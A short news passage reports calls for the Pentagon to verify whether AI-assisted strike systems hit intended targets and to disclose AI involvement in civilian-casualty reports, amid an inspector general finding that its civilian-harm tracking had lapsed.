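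Feldstein also asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual report on civilian casualties whether AI had contributed to an incident. The law behind that report does not specifically require this. The Pentagon would first have to record which strikes involved AI, and its ability to keep such records has been shrinking. An inspector general's review released in May found that the Pentagon had stopped funding its data platform on civilian harm, and that the senior committee responsible for the issue had stopped meeting.
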